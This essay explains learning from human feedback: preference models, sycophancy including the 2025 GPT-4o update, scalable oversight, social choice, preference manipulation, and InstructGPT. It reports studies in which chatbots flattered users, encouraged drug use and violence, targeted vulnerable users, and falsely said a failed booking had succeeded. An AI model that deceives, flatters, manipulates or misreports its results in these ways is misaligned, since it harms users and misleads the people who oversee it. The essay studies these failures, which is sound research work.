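Here a is how much attention the judge pays to the difference that matters, and d is any tendency to choose A regardless of its merit, perhaps because it comes first or looks more polished. If d is zero, a difference of 0.2 with full attention (a = 1) gives a 55% preference for A, and so does a difference of 2 with a = 0.1. Comparisons alone therefore can't distinguish a small difference from a large one that the judge mostly misses.

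Uneven attention can even produce the wrong ranking when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose that of three memos, A is the best, B is second and C is the worst. B and C follow the same outline, so they are easy to compare, and people prefer B 80% of the time. A has a different structure, which makes it hard to compare with the others, so people prefer it to B only 52% of the time and to C only 55%. If people compare each pair 100 times, A wins 107 times, B 128 and C 65. When every pair is compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B first even though the majority preferred A to each of the others.

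Low attention also makes comparisons less informative. The number of comparisons needed to tell which option is better grows with 1/a², so reducing a from 1 to 0.1 means collecting about 100 times as many. If a is zero, no number is enough. More data also doesn't overcome a strong enough bias. For example, with a true difference of 2 in A's favour, a at 0.1 and d at −0.5, people choose A only 43% of the time.

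Xing found more circular preferences in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would produce. Uneven attention would produce this pattern, but differences in taste could too. In a separate dataset of visual judgements, response times contained information, absent from individual choices, about the size of the difference. Recording response times might therefore help developers identify hidden differences.

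### Approval for agreeing

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to win approval by agreeing with users or flattering them, even when they are wrong. It is especially hard to correct through users' ratings, because people who hold a false belief tend to think an answer confirming it is correct.

Suppose users state a belief about a yes-or-no question and are right 80% of the time. A model that always agrees is also right 80% of the time. Another model is right 95% of the time, whether or not the user is right, so it agrees with users 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 77% of the time. If users approve of exactly the answers that match their beliefs, the model that always agrees gets 100% approval and the more accurate one gets 77%.

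*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested, across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. Selecting answers that scored well on a reward model, or training an assistant to produce them, also sometimes made the answers less truthful.

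Given these findings, human preferences are probably one cause of sycophancy, but not the only one. People also usually preferred answers with other good qualities, and a bias in the comparisons doesn't show how much of a finished assistant's behaviour came from those comparisons.

### The GPT-4o update

The best-known case came in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

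The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while their predicted thumbs-up scores are 0.5 and 0.9. Adding the thumbs-up score with a weight of 0.5 gives the candid answer the higher total, 1.25 to 0.85, but a weight of 2 puts the flattering answer ahead, 2.2 to 2.0.

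The company called this an early assessment and reported no experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up data. It had also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and had added more recent data. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Before release, the model had done well on most automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. The company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when measurements looked good.

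Users could see the flattery, but a thumbs-up records how an answer seems at the time, before an impulsive decision has had any consequences. Like engagement in recommender systems, it can be a poor guide to what people would endorse later. The case also suggests that people can sometimes recognise such a failure once they see enough of it, because early usage and user feedback had made it clear within two days of the full release that something was wrong.

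### What newer measurements add

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training to find the source of sycophancy. Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, models rarely abandoned an answer because the user objected, but every version tested after that stage abandoned answers for this reason. When the objection named another answer, most of these post-trained models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

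This links one form of sycophancy to post-training, but not specifically to human comparisons. Post-training usually starts by teaching a model to imitate example answers, which might also teach it to defer to users. The researchers also identified a second form of sycophancy with a different origin, so removing bias from the comparisons might not eliminate sycophancy entirely.

How sycophantic a model appears can also depend on how users phrase their opinions. *SWAY* (2026) scored six models on material that included posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Higher scores mean more sycophancy. When the wording conveyed high commitment to a view, Claude Opus scored 0.22 for a plain statement, 0.51 for an imperative and almost zero for a question. The Mistral model scored between 0.56 and 0.70 for all three.

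These tests may not measure exactly what users would call sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five ways of measuring sycophancy and criticizes the research for not checking how people perceive the answers. A test that counts every reversal as sycophancy would also penalize a model for changing its answer when the user has good evidence.

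### Why judging can be easier than doing

The main reply to these problems is that people can often judge work they could not have done themselves. The research programme in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) is based on the assumption that this holds for many of the tasks people want machines to do. For example, reviewers can assess a scientific paper and readers can recognise a good novel without being able to write one themselves.

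They also draw a comparison with computer science. Suppose someone wants a round trip through 30 towns, using only existing roads and visiting each town once. There are about 4.4 × 10³⁰ possible round trips, but checking a proposed one takes only 30 steps. If many useful tasks are also much easier to check than to solve, people can train systems that are much better than themselves at finding solutions.

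Leike and colleagues acknowledge that judging a yes-or-no answer can be as hard as working it out, because the answer contains so little to check. They argue that judging becomes easier than answering again if the person also asks for an explanation. Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment is a difficult case for this argument, because their models explained their choices and training made the explanations of wrong answers more convincing. An explanation helps only if the judge can check it against something reliable in the time available.

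Those judges worked without help, though. Leike and colleagues expected unaided people to have difficulty judging machine code, complicated corporate networks and actions with delayed effects, such as releasing a new gene into an ecosystem. For these cases, they propose using machines to help people judge other machines.

### Critiques, debate and recursive reward modelling

The simplest way to help someone assess a model's output is to give them a critique of it. Suppose a model writes a memo with 40 citations, one of them invented, and a lawyer has time to check only one. A random pick has a 2.5% chance of finding the fake. If a second model identifies the fake 60% of the time, checking the citation it flags raises the chance to 60%. The lawyer doesn't have to trust the second model, because looking up the case shows whether it exists.

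Training a critic to persuade people could teach it to raise impressive but mistaken objections. In a debate, another model can answer these objections by arguing for the opposite conclusion, and the person decides which argument is stronger. If one model makes a false claim, the other has an incentive to expose it, so the person may need to check only the point on which they disagree. This works best when the dispute ends in something the person can check, such as whether a court case exists, and is harder when it ends in a legal judgement the person doesn't understand.

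Recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues propose, extends the idea to a whole series of systems.

1. People train an assistant on a task that they can judge unaided, such as checking whether a source supports a claim.
2. The assistant helps them judge a harder task, such as reviewing an entire memo, and they use those judgements to train a second system.
3. The second system helps them judge a still harder task, and the process continues.

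To train a system that writes novels, for example, people might judge its work with the help of AI assistants that summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Most educated people could do each of these jobs, and each is easier than writing the novel. A person still makes the final decision, but machines do more and more of the judging.

The method needs a complete list of things to check. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, the system writing the novel may learn to copy. Leike and colleagues suggest training one system to propose the list and another to point out what is missing. That could help with an aspect that a person would recognise once it was mentioned, but only if one of the two systems identifies it.

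They also do not show whether mistakes accumulate. If each of five stages preserved the intended standard 95% of the time and no later stage repaired a mistake, the final stage would meet the standard only 77% of the time. Checks could prevent this. If three assistants were each wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes were independent, the majority would be wrong only 2.8% of the time. But reward models in an ensemble can make the same mistakes, and if the assistants always did so, the majority would be wrong 10% of the time.

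Some experiments support machine assistance. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive language models led to more truthful answers, and McAleese and colleagues reported the same year that model-written critiques help catch bugs in model-written code. But Wen and colleagues, who cite both studies, note that most studies of such methods had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They name one exception, Saunders and colleagues' 2022 study of critiques.

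Assistants that help judges catch ordinary mistakes may still fail when a policy is trained on the assisted judgements, because training changes which mistakes remain. If assisted judges catch invented citations, the policy will learn to produce fewer of them, but it may produce more of the mistakes that both the judges and their assistants miss. A good test would be to repeat the experiment of Wen and colleagues with assisted judges, train the policy on their judgements, and have experts check the results without a time limit. If approval and correctness rose together, and kept doing so with further training, that would be strong evidence that assistance had enabled the judges to assess outcomes in that task.

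Even then, the result would apply only where experts can establish the right answer. They could assess a month-long project by waiting to see how it turned out. But the important effects of releasing a gene into an ecosystem might take decades to appear, and until then nobody could check an assistant's predictions against the outcome.

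## Preferences that differ, change or are influenced by the system

Judges who see and understand everything can still want different things. Suppose a homework assistant can give a short answer (A) or one that explains each step (B). A is worth 1 point more than B to 60% of pupils, who find the steps slightly tedious. B is worth 10 points more than A to the other 40%, who can't follow the answer without them. Choosing A instead of B changes the average benefit per pupil by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10 = −3.4 points, so B is better on average.

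If every pupil always picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, A's reward is then about 0.41 higher than the other answer's. If β is 0.1 and the policy initially gives both answers equally often, the trained policy gives A 98% of the time. Adding more pupils would only make the 60% estimate more precise.

Occasional mistakes by the pupils would help. If their error rates follow the Bradley–Terry model, pupils who prefer A by 1 point choose it only 73% of the time, while those who prefer B by 10 points almost never choose A. A then wins 44% of comparisons, so B gets the higher reward. But this works only when the majority's preference is weak. If the majority preferred A by 2 points instead of 1, A would win 53% of comparisons, although B would still be better by 2.8 points on average.

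### What one reward model does with many judges

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a judgement but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is. In the paper's example, a company trains a chatbot on feedback from students applying to college. Most of these students come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which slightly helps the majority but badly harms students who need the money.

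They prove that a standard reward model trained on unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of judges who prefer it to each alternative. Suppose 60% of judges rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
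|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward, although a majority prefers A to both other answers. Without C, A would get the highest reward, so adding an answer that everyone considers worse than B changes the order of A and B. In RLHF the policy generates the answers that people compare, so its weak answers can affect the ranking of its good ones. Ranking B above A isn't necessarily bad, since nobody ranks B last and 40% of judges rank A last.

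The Borda count also gives judges a reason to lie. If slightly more than a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's score would drop below 60% and A would win. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, in particular random dictatorship, which picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. The person picked can only lose by lying, but nobody else's preferences affect the outcome.

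Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the standard method ranks options by average benefit if the differences between judges act like the same kind of random noise on every option. But in general, no method can recover average benefit from such comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the homework example, the judges would make the same choices if the majority preferred A by 10 points and the minority preferred the other option by 1, and A would then have the higher average benefit.

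### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Kenneth Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. He required that the group prefer A to B whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of A and B depend only on how people rank those two. In 1951 he proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's preferences always decide the outcome, meets all these requirements.

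*AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem to RLHF and concludes that any voting rule with the other properties must give all authority to one person. Developers can still aggregate preferences fairly if they give up one of the other requirements. The Borda count gives up the requirement that C not affect how A and B are ranked. Majority voting gives up consistency. If one person ranks the answers A > B > C, another B > C > A and a third C > A > B, each person is consistent, but majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

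With only two options, majority voting meets all of Arrow's conditions. His theorem also doesn't cover rules that use the strength of people's preferences, or systems that give each person a different answer. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), point to a large literature on what weakening Arrow's conditions makes possible. They want developers to use this literature when deciding how to combine people's feedback.

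### How much people differ

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) studied disagreement among real people. They asked 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models and rate the answers. Participants chose their own topics, but the researchers encouraged them to spend some conversations on their values or on controversial topics.

The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Compared with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven places in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, because rankings from samples of 100 people varied a lot.

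The researchers also used the real ratings to simulate letting one group choose a model for everyone. When 100 American men chose, their choice tended to suit other people less well than the choice of a representative group of 100. When 100 white Americans chose, average ratings across the population looked slightly better than with a representative group, but non-white participants were worse off. As in the Pell Grant example, a minority can lose out even when the average is good.

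No model was the favourite of a majority. The most popular one among Americans had a 45% chance of being a person's favourite out of four, compared with 25% if people chose at random. Part of this spread probably comes from people answering inconsistently. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study with 530 of the same people, found that a participant's ratings and ranking of the same four conversations agreed on the favourite only 68.8% of the time.

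### Ways to handle disagreement

The most obvious way to handle differing tastes is to train a separate reward model or policy for each person. The follow-up study tested this by training a pooled model on everyone's 2023 ratings and a personal model that also learned a short numerical profile of each participant. When participants saw one answer from each of four models, they chose the personal model's answer 31.8% of the time, the pooled model's 28.5%, an untuned model's 22.0%, and that of a model given a written description of the user 17.7%. After longer conversations, the personal model's average rating was only 1.46 points out of 100 higher than the pooled model's.

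This suggests that ordinary pooling captures most of what people want from a general chatbot. But participants gave only about 46 ratings each, all of short answers, which may not be enough to learn a person's tastes. Personal models also can't settle shared decisions, such as what a robot should do with a family's living room.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that predicts a range of values for each answer instead of one number, so that developers can see where judges probably disagree. They tested it on data in which half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, with no labels to tell the two halves apart in training. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher 25.1% of the time. Scoring each answer by a value near the bottom of its predicted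 range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. But the disagreement in this test came from two sets of instructions that everyone would want an assistant to follow. When people's values conflict, the method can detect the disagreement but can't determine whose preference should prevail.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists methods that make this choice explicit, though it warns that some of the links to voting theory are still at the preprint stage. One of these methods, MaxMin-RLHF, is designed to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. In the homework example it would choose B, because A leaves one group 10 points worse off and B leaves the other only 1 point worse off. It would still choose B if only 1% of pupils preferred B, instead of 40%, so a tiny group with extreme preferences could determine the outcome.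 The method also requires a measure of how strongly each group holds its preferences.

Nash learning from human feedback looks for a policy that no other policy beats in a majority of comparisons. It would choose A in the homework example. If preferences among three answers formed a circle with 60–40 majorities, it would give each answer a third of the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) connects this method to maximal lotteries, a much older voting rule. Nash learning handles circles better than the Bradley–Terry model, but it still ignores how strongly the minority feels.

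### Preferences that form and drift

People often form a preference only when someone asks for it, but all these methods assume that each judge already has one. *PRISM-X* could identify each participant's favourite of four models from their ratings, their rankings, the price they would pay, or their behaviour during the conversations. Ratings and prices gave the same favourite 72.3% of the time. Participants' opinions and their behaviour, such as which model they spoke to first, gave the same favourite only about 30 to 39% of the time. Some of this disagreement must be measurement error, but people with no settled ranking of the models would also produce it.

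In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when numbers can represent a person's preferences. They considered choices between gambles with known probabilities and gave conditions that economists now usually state as four axioms.

- **Completeness.** Given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
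- **Continuity.** If a person prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence.** If a person prefers A to B, replacing B with A in any gamble makes the gamble better.

Someone who satisfies all four axioms chooses as if maximising the average of some utility function. Preferences that people form while answering are hardest to reconcile with completeness, because there may be no preference until someone asks the question. Most datasets force a choice, without the "impossible to compare" option that Christiano and colleagues offered. Transitivity can also fail if each comparison brings different considerations to mind. For example, someone comparing flats might think about the rent for one pair and the noise for another.

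A person's preferences can drift without violating any of the four axioms. The person could satisfy all of them on Monday and again on Friday, but with a different utility function. Drift does violate the extra assumption that one reward function describes the person on both days.

The axioms also leave the unit of utility arbitrary, which matters for the homework example. Dividing the minority's utilities by ten would represent their choices equally well, but the average would then favour A by 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 points. The claim that B is better therefore depends on a judgement that the minority has more at stake. Most people would accept this judgement about students who can't afford college without a grant, but it is much harder to defend when people disagree about writing style.

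The best evidence on drift in *PRISM-X* suggests that people's preferences changed little. In 2023, each participant wrote a short description of how an AI model should behave. By 2025, the share of these people who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, yet 92.0% agreed that their old description still reflected what they wanted. Nearly half edited it when given the chance, but most edits were small. However, people may be inclined to agree with their own words, and they can still value honesty or politeness in general while changing their minds about particular answers.

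### When changing the user pays

Most troublingly, the system itself may change users' preferences. A system rewarded during training for satisfying users can raise its reward by giving them what they want or by making them want things that are easier to provide.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with simulated users. Each user's tastes were a direction on a circle, and users with certain tastes chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage. Tastes gradually shifted in response to what the recommender showed. The researchers trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement, another to maximise long-run engagement, and a third to maximise long-run engagement with a penalty for shifting tastes. They scored each recommender's selections by the users' tastes at the time, their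 original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed from seeing random items.

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Original tastes | Tastes after random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender was the most engaging, but it moved users' tastes towards a single point, and its selections were almost worthless when judged by the users' original tastes. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30% and kept tastes much closer to where they would otherwise have been. A version that estimated users' tastes from their recorded choices, without being told how those tastes changed, worked nearly as well.

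The simulation shows that this incentive can exist and that a penalty can counter it. But the researchers designed the users so that the recommender would gain by shifting their tastes. The penalty also used the same two comparisons as the last two columns, so improvement in those columns is unsurprising. In 2022 the researchers wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence recommenders have in practice.

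### Whose preferences should count

A penalty treats some version of the user's preferences as the right one. In a later formal study, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and others ask which version that should be. In their main example, a recommender can turn a user called Bob into a conspiracy theorist. He initially values this at −100, but once converted, he values each further recommendation of conspiracy content at 100. If doing nothing is worth 0, converting him is worth −100 in total after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that maximises Bob's total satisfaction, as he judges it at each step, will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

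The study compares eight possible objectives and finds a weakness in each.

| The system tries to satisfy | Weakness |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It can pay to change the person, as with Bob |
| The person's final preferences | Any manipulation that ends in approval counts as a success |
| The person's original preferences | The system may prevent a change of mind that the person would have welcomed |
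| The preferences the person would have had without the system | The system has no reason to help the person develop better ones |
| Preferences at each moment, without altering their natural course | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| Preferences at the next moment only | Quick forms of influence, such as clickbait, still pay |
| One set of preferences chosen as correct | Someone has to decide which set is correct |
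| Every set of preferences the person might have, at least as well as doing nothing would | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Even an objective based on a fixed set of preferences can lead a system to change a person's preferences. For example, Derek dreams of being a poet, but would hate the life if he tried it. A system that serves his original preferences will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one, however unhappy he is.

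These are toy examples with no data from users. They show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. The study suggests that there may be no fully satisfactory objective, but it doesn't prove that every possible one fails.

### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a chatbot would learn harmful ways of winning approval. They repeatedly retrained a small Llama model that already had safety training, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback from users simulated by language models.

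Within a few rounds, the chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users the booking had succeeded. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it left out the risks and made them more likely to go ahead.

In those tests every user rewarded harmful answers. When the researchers made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations vulnerable in this way, the chatbot learned to recognise them and gave everyone else appropriate advice. Suppose ordinary users approve of good advice 80% of the time and vulnerable users only 30%, but vulnerable users approve of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. Giving everyone good advice gets 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.3 = 79.0% approval. Encouraging only the vulnerable users raises this to 80.2%. Even this small gain can still affect what the model learns,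 and anyone checking average behaviour could easily miss the harm. With 2% of users vulnerable, the trained model scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language.

The remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. But in the booking test, the chatbot stopped lying and learned to talk users out of booking instead.

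In most of these results, the system exploits users as they are rather than changing what they want. The conversations about smoking come closest to showing such a change, because users who took the chatbot's advice became easier to please. However, Williams and colleagues had programmed these users to enjoy the harmful activity and rate later answers more highly, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

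In *PRISM-X*, GPT-4o played the participants and reproduced the overall ranking of the four models. But even when it read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time. Simulated users may therefore be a poor guide to how a particular vulnerable person would react, even if they reflect broad tendencies well.

The evidence from real people in the same study is more limited but points in a similar direction. Models trained on participants' ratings became more sycophantic and more inclined to present themselves as a friend, and participants gave higher ratings to conversations with more of both traits. The study did not measure whether these conversations changed the participants.

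The findings also raise a concern about personal reward models. Information about a person's tastes can help a system serve that person better, but it can also reveal how to exploit them. Asking people about their preferences may be better than inferring them from behaviour. *PRISM-X* participants rated the acceptability of methods that ask at 74.2 out of 100 on average, compared with 52.5 for methods that infer preferences from things like chat history or personality.

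### Which influence is legitimate

Some influence is welcome, since people go to teachers and therapists partly to change. Bob's numbers could also describe someone who hates exercise, starts anyway and comes to love it. Most people would approve of one change and not the other, so we can't tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate.

Approval isn't a reliable test of whether a change in someone's preferences is acceptable either. Requiring approval in advance would rule out changes that people are later glad of, while accepting approval afterwards would allow any manipulation that succeeded in winning it. The preferences a person would have had without the system aren't a neutral standard, because friends, advertisers and other apps would have influenced them instead.

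*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* is cautiously optimistic because people manage to help one another acceptably without a complete theory of legitimate influence. Developers could restrict the means of influence, for instance by forbidding lies, without deciding which preferences people ought to have. But the booking test shows that this is difficult, since the chatbot found another way to avoid admitting its failure.

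*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target. It denies that rational people must follow expected utility theory, the approach based on axioms like those above, and points out that the theory doesn't establish which preferences are acceptable. The paper proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone affected negotiate and agree on those standards. The designers of Bob's recommender would then ask what it owes its users, rather than which version of Bob it should satisfy.

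People also disagree about standards, so combining their views is still a problem, but they may disagree less about standards than about particular answers. PRISM participants rated the importance of factual, fluent and helpful answers at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little variation. When asked whether a model should reflect their own values, they averaged 54 and varied much more. People therefore seem to agree on some standards, although those who agree that answers should be helpful may still disagree about what helps.

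Negotiating every case would also take too long. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that systems use quicker methods to approximate what the people affected would agree to. The tidying robot might follow a simple rule, such as never throwing away a drawing without asking the child who made it. The family would still have to check whether they accepted the results, and the child and her parents might disagree.

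## What carried over to language models and physical robots

The best evidence against the non-transfer argument is that the method kept working when researchers moved it from simulated robots to text. Nobody can list in advance everything people will ask a language model, yet human rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts were enough to make one of the largest models of its time much more useful.

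How far this counts against the argument depends on what carried over. The algorithm did if the same procedure runs on a new kind of task, and the performance did too if people like the results there. Developers would most like to carry over the assurance that a system has learned the goal they intended, but good results on familiar requests don't provide that assurance.

### From story endings to summaries

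Ziegler and colleagues started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, and trained it to continue passages of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. After training on 5,000 human choices, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original's 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices instead made no clear difference. The researchers also trained a model to score well on an automatic classifier of positive and negative product reviews. People preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time, so the choices contained information about people's preferences that the classifier lacked.

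The same team then trained models to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using 60,000 human choices for each. The labellers preferred the models' summaries to summaries written by people 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. The researchers distrusted this success because the models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit and 98% for news. The labellers also preferred summaries from a program that copied the first three sentences to the models' summaries, by 55% to 45% for Reddit and 60% to 40% for news.

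Copying made the summaries more accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind and found that 26 Reddit summaries and 29 news summaries were accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human summaries. But their instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and did not mention copying, and a labeller could work quickly by looking mainly for copied sentences. When choosing the best of four Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time and with the labellers only 46%, where guessing would give 25%. The algorithm carried over to text and performed well by the labellers' judgements, but those judgements differed from what the researchers wanted.

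Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tried to close that gap in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They gave labellers detailed training, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and collected comparisons in large batches, which made quality easier to check. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% of pairs, and researchers agreed with one another on 73%. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones, because guessing between two summaries gives 50% agreement.

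A model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained using about 65,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, wrote summaries that beat those by the posts' authors 61% of the time. A model ten times its size that learned only by imitation did so 43% of the time. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 65% of the time, even after a correction for its longer summaries. The study had no equally expensive set of new human-written examples for training an imitation model, so better data may explain part of the advantage over imitation.

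The researchers then gave the models news articles to summarize, which had not appeared in the feedback. The larger model did almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although its summaries were about half as long. Its reward model agreed with people on 66.5% of comparisons between news summaries, nearly as often as people agreed with one another (66.9%).

This directly tested the method on new material, and the method passed. The standard was low, however, because labellers preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the reference summary. The two tasks were also alike in the ways that matter to the non-transfer argument, since a person can read a Reddit post or a news article in a few minutes, and the researchers had decided in advance what made a summary good. The result therefore shows transfer from one nearly closed task to another.

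Stiennon and colleagues also found that the reward model had learned a lot about meaning. When labellers improved a summary with a small edit, the model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. It almost always gave a summary a lower score when someone had swapped the roles of the people in it. But the model had also learned a bias towards longer summaries that people largely didn't share. When the improvement made the summary shorter, it scored the better version higher only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people.

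### InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method to prompts from OpenAI's customers. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, with a ranking of nine giving 36 pairs to compare. The researchers applied the usual loop to GPT-3, a language model with up to 175 billion parameters, and then ran several tests that departed from the training data.

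| What differed from training | Result |
|---|---|
| Prompts from customers whose data was not used in training | Labellers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples |
| Prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, not to early InstructGPT models | Much the same preferences |
| Labellers who had produced no training data | Preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original labellers |
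| Reward models judging a group of labellers left out of their training | Accuracy of 69.6%, compared with 72.4% for labellers included in it |
| Languages other than English | Sometimes followed instructions, but often replied in English; no success rate |
| Questions about computer code | Answered more reliably than GPT-3; no overall success rate |

Labellers preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The imitation and reinforcement-learning stages for the largest InstructGPT model took under 2% of the computing power of GPT-3's original training.

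The researchers also compared InstructGPT with GPT-3 models trained on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Such collections favour tasks that a program can score, such as classification. On customers' prompts, labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. About 57% of those prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering. For open-ended requests, training on rankings of that kind of answer worked better than training on many more examples of closed tasks, though the training methods differed as well as the data.

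Preference rates measure only what labellers like, so they could hide failures that labellers don't notice. But the study also found improvements in truthfulness that more polished writing alone would not easily explain. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

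The evidence about new labellers is weaker because they came from the same companies as the original ones, although they hadn't taken the same screening test. They agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the original labellers. Most of the original group were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and over 96% of the training data was in English. The published examples in other languages and code show some generalisation, but the researchers picked the prompts to illustrate it.

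### Why so little feedback was enough

The simulated robots began by moving at random, so feedback had to guide them to every part of a skill. GPT-3 had learned from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone ranked its answers, so it could already produce helpful explanations, evasive ones and nonsense. The main proposed explanation for the success of language models is that feedback selects among behaviours learned in pretraining, and that pretraining also supplies much of what the feedback doesn't specify.

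The best policy under a KL penalty weights each answer by its starting probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 1, the starting model gives a good kind of answer 5% of the time, and all its other answers have equal rewards. The good kind then needs a reward about 2.9 points higher than the others to reach 50%. If the model gives it only once in a billion attempts, the reward must be about 20.7 points higher. In practice, training would also have trouble finding such a rare answer, since an answer has to appear before it can earn a reward.

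The summarisers that learned to copy fit this account. GPT-2 sometimes copied sentences before it received any feedback, and those sentences were usually accurate. Feedback then made copying its dominant behaviour. Selection among existing behaviours explains why little feedback is needed, but it doesn't ensure that feedback selects the right one.

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed a stronger version of the explanation, called the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style or format to use with people. Supporters have pointed out that this later training needs few examples and only has to change a few parameters, and that sometimes a prompt alone is enough. Critics, including Raghavendra and colleagues in 2024, replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving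 with much more of this later training.

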